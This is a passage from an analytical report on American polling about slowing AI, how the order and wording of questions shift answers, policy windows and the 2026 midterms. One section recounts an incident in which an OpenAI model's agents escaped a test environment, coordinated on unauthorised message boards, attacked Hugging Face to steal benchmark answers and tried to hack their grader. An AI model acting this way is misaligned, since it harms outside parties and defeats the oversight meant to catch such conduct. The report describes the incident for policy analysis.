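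A month later the AI Policy Institute got a very different result. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose a "careful controlled approach" over moving quickly to build the most powerful systems. TIME presented this as scepticism about racing China. Public opinion cannot have changed that much in a month, but the questions differed greatly. The institute described its careful option as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, while the option in the May survey meant giving a rival the lead.

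| Date | Poll | What caution might cost | For caution | For speed or leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dupont and colleagues | Slower development and a Chinese lead | 35% | 43% |
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute, in Tech Newsday | Moving less quickly | 75% in each party | Not reported |
| 2025 | Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| December 2025 | Fox News, in Balara | Less rapid advancement | About 80% | About 20% |
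| April 2026 | Change Research, in Swartz | Possibly a Chinese lead | Majority | Minority |

Support for caution was lowest when choosing it meant accepting that China would lead. Change Research's result suggests that voters have since become more willing to accept this, which would fit the growing pessimism in Quinnipiac's surveys. But "stricter rules" that might lose the lead are easier to support than "slowing down" and letting China take it. Only repeating the 2024 question word for word would show how much opinion has changed.

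### How the order of questions changes answers

In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters then asked respondents to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for limits fell to 50%, and support for allowing rapid development rose to 33%.

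Repeating the question after a reminder about China is probably closer to a real debate than asking it once, since opponents of a pause would bring up China constantly. But supporters would argue their side too, and the survey gave respondents only one side's argument before repeating the question. This may also have led some respondents to guess which answer the pollster wanted. A fairer test would remind a random half of the sample about China and the other half about the loss of control. Even after hearing only about China, more respondents wanted limits than speed.

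In the same survey, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. This distrust could make domestic rules more attractive than a treaty, because they don't depend on a promise from China. It could equally make voters reject any slowdown, if they assume China would use the slowdown to get ahead.

### Wanting both caution and leadership

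Several polls show strong support for American leadership in AI. In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 72% answered 6 or more. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes from this that the public sees AI as a competition the country must win, but a 6 is only one point above the midpoint, which is too weak to support that conclusion. About 45% answered 9 or 10, close to the 43% who called American leadership extremely or very important in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June.

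Neither question mentioned possible downsides of leadership. When AP-NORC asked people to rate several priorities for the government's approach to AI, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

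Gallup found that 80% of respondents favoured safety rules for AI even if development slows, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of respondents (80 + 79 − 100) must therefore hold both views.

People can consistently want both safety and leadership in AI as long as their country is ahead. A three-month pause would use up part of the United States' lead of four to eight months, and someone who wanted both could support it. The two goals conflict only when a slowdown lasts long enough for China to catch up. Pollsters rarely say how long a pause would last, so their results cannot show how many months voters would accept. The majorities for caution are good evidence that the public supports a short slowdown, but weak evidence that it supports one lasting years.

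Most Americans also don't know that their country is ahead. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal, and a third were not sure. An argument that America can safely slow down because it leads would therefore puzzle many voters. Those who believe China leads might see a pause as falling further behind, while others might reason that there is no lead to lose. Pew's figures do not show which reaction is more common. A campaign for a pause might first have to persuade people that America is ahead.

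### Party differences

Democrats and Republicans agree most on general aims. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The two groups differ more on questions about speed, leadership or other countries.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if development slows | 88% | 79% | Gallup, in Vigers and Lall |
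| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC, in Labow |
| American leadership is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center |
| The US should act independently on AI regulation | About 40% | About 60% | Fox News, in Balara |

The last row comes from a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Overall, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Support for acting alone was much lower in Gallup's poll, where only 14% wanted the country to advance AI technology independently and 42% preferred a broad coalition of allies. But Gallup asked about developing AI and Fox News asked about regulating it, and people may want allies for development but not for regulation.

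A unilateral slowdown combines a policy that Democrats like more with a method that Republicans like more. It could be a natural compromise, but it could just as easily satisfy neither party, because many Democrats would prefer coordination and many Republicans would worry about leadership. The two parties' voters are not yet far apart on whether AI needs more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, found that majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. When asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, which is a very large gap but the smallest of the eight.

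*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that political ideology had no effect on whether people thought AI required regulation. This is consistent with the American pattern, because the question was very general. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so Beijing might face little public resistance if it tightened its own rules. However, Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise AI policy in a survey, and agreeing that AI needs regulation does not imply wanting Chinese companies to stop.

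### Who paid for the polls

Organisations that want slower or safer AI paid for several of the polls that found the most support for slowing it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The institute also organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The AI Policy Institute supports regulation and recruits respondents from online panels that people choose to join, which makes its samples less reliable than Gallup's or Pew's. Alex Bores, whom the AI industry campaigned against when he ran for Congress in New York, launched the group behind a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters.

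Poll sponsors can usually get the results they want by choosing the questions. Bores's poll asked whether the American public or Silicon Valley billionaires should decide the future of AI, and few people would choose the billionaires. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half the voters in the same poll said AI was moving too fast, but that AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about, a result the sponsor cannot have wanted.

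The other side has sponsors too. The director of the Center for Data Innovation, who wants America to stay on the AI frontier, wrote the foreword to the May 2024 survey in which more people chose staying on the frontier than chose responsibility, but the survey's wording was fairly balanced. Results are most persuasive when they run against the sponsor's interest. SCSP exists to strengthen America's position in technological competition, yet its survey with Gallup found nearly nine times as many people for safety rules as for speed.

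### A pause by the United States alone

None of these pollsters asked directly whether the American government should make American companies pause while Chinese companies carry on. Quinnipiac came close in September 2026 when it asked what AI companies in the United States should do. 30% said they should stop and 47% said they should slow down, for a total of 77%. But the question did not specify whether foreign companies would do the same, and some respondents may have imagined that everyone would slow down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% in the same poll put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. That question included the risk of losing position but did not name the country that would benefit.

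The May 2024 question is still the closest to a direct question about slowing AI alone, since it described an American slowdown that would let China lead. But that scenario was harsher than the policy most supporters of unilateral action propose. Under the AI Futures Project's escape clause, voters would be choosing a smaller American lead rather than a Chinese one. A useful poll would state how long the pause would last and that China had not agreed to join. It would then present a different outcome to each randomly assigned group: America keeps most of its lead, China catches up, or China moves ahead. The drop in support between groups would show how much of the lead voters were willing to give up.

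Voters want rules for AI but trust few of the people who might write them or impose a pause. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% thought the tech industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. Only 11% chose the president, who could act fastest, by using the Defense Production Act. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Voters also don't want Washington to shut out the states. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them do so until Congress acts.

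## How awareness of AI threats becomes political action

In most polls since 2024, Americans have favoured a careful approach to AI, yet Congress has passed no law that limits frontier development. Public awareness can produce such a law only if people hear about a threat, believe it, rank it above other problems, and then reward politicians who act on it. The resulting bill also has to survive lobbying and, at present, a hostile president.

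Most polls measure what people believe, but politicians care more about how highly people rank an issue. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when the public ranks an issue below other problems (low salience), officials and organised interests largely settle policy among themselves. This is how 80% of people can support safety rules while no federal rules exist. A senator who ignores that majority loses few votes, while an AI company with billions at stake will fight over every clause.

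### Policy windows and focusing events

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why Congress neglects a problem for years and then suddenly acts. He described three streams that mostly run separately: the problems officials worry about, the solutions specialists have prepared, and the political mood and who holds office. When the streams meet, a policy window opens briefly, and people with a finished proposal can get it passed.

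Accidents often open these windows. Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, called such accidents focusing events. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and they strike a particular place or group. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, which gives defenders of the status quo little time to prepare. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing about an oil-spill law since the 1970s and passed one 17 months after the spill.

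On Kingdon's account, the same AI incident could produce a law in one year and nothing in another, depending on whether a bill was ready and who was president. Birkland's work suggests that visible damage would move Congress more than an equally alarming laboratory result, but that organised groups have to be there to exploit it. On both accounts, a warning shot creates an opportunity for legislation but does not guarantee it. A law may also come too late. If Congress took 17 months again, a law prompted by an incident in July 2026 would arrive in December 2027, and some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

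### What warnings change in experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes. In three experiments in the first half of 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read either five headlines with short summaries or none. The headlines were about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits.

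In two of the experiments, the catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People remained more worried about nearer harms throughout. In one experiment, readers rated the impact of nearer harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggested some distraction, but the result was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Extinction warnings therefore don't seem to reduce people's worry about other harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the warnings could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from those harms, which a survey of individuals cannot detect.

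A longer and more personal message may have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, the president of MIRI, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put objections to him for another 35. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for six and stayed the same for 54. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

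This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, there was no control group, and the second survey came the same evening. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so few people were left to persuade.

Few experiments follow people for long. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did, though it studied persuasion in general, not warnings about AI. When the researchers contacted participants again in September, the effect of talking to an AI had shrunk substantially, and the effect of talking to a human persuader was no longer detectable. In one of the studies, which tried to get people to donate to charity, neither effect was detectable on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The midterm elections came three and a half months after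 OpenAI's July disclosure, so a brief period of news coverage could have lost much of its effect by then.

People may also change their beliefs without changing their behaviour. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, 482 of 993 people read that AI tools could erode quantitative skills in the long run. Their beliefs shifted considerably, by 0.43 standard deviations. They were willing to pay as much for the tools as before, but their support for restrictions on everyone rose. This makes sense if people don't want to fall behind others. It is encouraging for supporters of a law that binds every American company, but voters who reason the same way about countries would want China to be restricted too.

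### Which warnings people find persuasive

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, covering six themes, would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, closely followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction ranked last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should mobilise people around everyday concerns, and that the resulting pressure would also help against the larger risks.

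The ranking is useful, but it shows only which message people prefer. Nobody measured whether any message changed people's minds or led them to make a phone call. In the accompanying focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the issue to politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

In July and August 2026, Engagious, a research firm that has focus groups turn a dial as they listen, tested a script that combined the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script began with jobs, children and data centres and moved on to catastrophe. In the first round, the script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second, it described how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and scepticism about future dangers largely disappeared.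 Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds and reported neither sample sizes nor a control group, so the story about the attack may not explain the whole change.

Participants in both rounds supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, including government testing, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". In the first round, they did so whether or not they worried about catastrophe. None of the six policies was a pause, so a campaigner could win participants' full support for them without winning support for slowing down.

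None of this research is strong evidence about how people vote. Participants hear one message, usually without an opponent's reply, and answer within minutes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign persuades 10% of voters to favour a pause, and 5% of those care enough to switch candidates. The campaign would change the votes of only 0.5% of voters, and only in races where the candidates disagree about AI. An experiment that measures only how many people are persuaded can therefore make a campaign look far more powerful than it is.

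### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident is the closest thing so far to a warning shot, a phrase OpenAI itself used, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI*. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off an unreleased model's safety features and was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks. Instead of solving the tasks, the model's agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

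The agents coordinated through unauthorised message boards. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's investigation, reports that METR had data on 1,206 agents and that about 700 of the transcripts showed signs of taking part in the attack. In three transcripts the agent's reasoning raised the possibility of warning humans, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to. Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

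Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Technology writers and policy groups took it up at once. Willison, in a headline the next day, called it science fiction that had happened, and Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called it a "historic inflection point". Yet much of the public never became aware of it. Most of the people in Engagious's second round of focus groups, in mid-August, had not heard of it. The incident had no photographs and no injured victims, and it did minimal economic damage.

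People inside the industry reacted far more strongly. OpenAI paused its training, more than 1,100 employees signed the July letter, and Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. These reactions did not depend on voters. About a thousand well-placed people who understood the technical details did more to put pacing on the agenda than years of polls, though they could not make it law.

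Officials in Washington mostly asked questions. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Within days, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the kill-switch bill. On 3 August, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

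A week later, 29 members of Congress demanded that OpenAI release the logs, and 22 wrote to Anthropic about three cases in which its models had breached other organisations' systems. *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that House Democrats also wanted both chief executives to testify under oath. OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide the logs, and Representative Casar called its answer "insufficient" in a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. The White House Accord of September was voluntary, and no AI bill had become law by early December.

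Kingdon's account fits this outcome well. Officials had noticed the problem and Congress had dozens of bills to choose from, but the president opposed regulation and his party controlled both houses. The incident was sudden and alarming, but it also fell short as a focusing event because it did little harm that ordinary voters could see. A worse incident would draw more attention, but regulation would still face opposition from the same president.

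### AI in the November midterms

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million in independent spending on the elections of 3 November by AI-focused super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums. Groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour safety rules or a populist line against AI companies spent $44.4 million. The main industry network, Leading the Future, had received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. These gifts alone are well over twice what the industry side spent, so it may have plenty left for 2028.

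The results went badly for the industry. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against 11 candidates between them, all of whom lost. In ten states, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them at least partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) treats the result as a vote for guardrails, a reading that suits her party. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes outside certain local races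 and ballot measures. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy.

The exit poll is weaker evidence for the first view than it looks. Only six weeks earlier, AI had come last when voters were asked which of 13 issues they cared about. In that survey voters had to choose among the issues, whereas in the exit poll they could call AI a major factor along with prices, health care and corruption. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill would have said yes.

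The campaign groups' perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because it came in a Democratic landslide and their side outspent the industry by about 60%. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who did not. Until someone makes that comparison, Hashim's reading is the safest, though data centres are the clear exception.

That exception shows what awareness can achieve when people have something nearby to vote on. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, voters would have slowed AI more than Congress ever has, without waiting for China. But it would be a poor way to pace AI, because companies could still devote their existing chips to automated research, and a shortage of new ones would shrink the American lead in compute that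 any longer slowdown depends on.

### When fear of AI becomes fear of China

Awareness of a dangerous technology can also start a race. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Their warning helped start the American bomb programme, which continued after it became clear that Germany was nowhere near building one. AI has followed a similar path. Amodei has worried about AI for years, and he defends building it partly by arguing that abstaining "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

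Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters of the ban said America would otherwise lose the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, on how this argument works in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

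The ban is a counter-example, because the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. Voters seem to resist the argument too. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, a reminder about China weakened support for limits on AI but did not reverse it. Swartz reports a majority for stricter rules that held even when the question mentioned a Chinese lead. The racing argument probably sways officials, who would take the blame for losing, more than it sways the public.

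Its force also depends on which threat people have in mind. People who picture AI as a weapon that works will want their own country to have it first, while those who picture AI that nobody can control will care much less about who builds it. Campaigners who stress AI-designed weapons or cyberattacks by foreign powers may therefore raise concern while weakening the case for slowing down. The Hugging Face story avoids this problem because the attackers were an American company's own agents and no foreign government was involved.

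GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from 2019, concluded from an early survey experiment that warnings about an arms race with China need to explain the trade-offs between policies, because people can otherwise agree both that racing is dangerous and that America should stay ahead. Engagious found something similar among conservative men. Some feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Thinking about China had made them doubt a slowdown by America alone but had not led them to support a race.

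### Distrust, party loyalty and fatigue

When AI executives warn about their own products, listeners may suspect marketing or a plan to keep competitors out. Such warnings did not move the conservatives in the first round of dial tests. Evidence from an incident, checked by outsiders such as METR, avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require trusting an executive. Distrust of companies may not reduce support for regulation anyway. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that, across seven countries, people who thought AI was risky or knew more about it supported regulation more strongly, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

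Party loyalty is a bigger obstacle. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that two years later almost no Democrats viewed them favourably and Republicans had warmed to them. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and followed AI bills in three states. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, which interest groups take part, and which committees or agencies handle it. The midterms may have triggered at least one of these, since AI regulation now looks like a Democratic cause.

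This matters because Trump could veto a pacing law. Hashim's count on the morning after the election gave Democrats up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for the law, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center says either party could benefit from convincing voters it has the right approach, and Republicans such as Moran have already sponsored AI bills. But getting 40 Republicans to defy their own president would be much harder than getting a joint letter to OpenAI signed.

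People who become aware of AI threats can also direct their political effort at more immediate problems. The Annenberg survey found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and only 21% supported them, and that 41% of workers were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Irwin and colleagues argue that Democrats now need AI policies that voters can feel in their daily lives. Cheaper electricity would qualify, but a limit on research inside Anthropic would not, because voters would not notice a disaster that it prevented.

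Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that the same voters, organisations and politicians can push for both. Engagious's script partly supports this, since its listeners stayed with it as it moved from jobs to catastrophe. But such a coalition still needs someone to insist on the less popular demand during negotiations. Otherwise, Congress could satisfy most of the coalition with help for displaced workers and rules for data centres, while frontier development continued as fast as before.

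People may also get used to AI incidents. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem typically rises with alarm, falls as people realise what a solution would require them to give up, and then shifts to something else. AI companies already disclose break-ins by their own models often enough that the next one may get little news coverage. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives hardly changed between March and September 2026, despite the events of those months.

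Downs was writing mainly about environmental problems that changed slowly, whereas AI becomes more capable every few months, so the next incident may be much worse than the last. Politicians can also revive interest in an old incident. The Democrats who wanted OpenAI's logs in August were in the minority and could only ask for them. From January their committees can issue subpoenas, and public hearings could inform people who missed the Hugging Face attack the first time.
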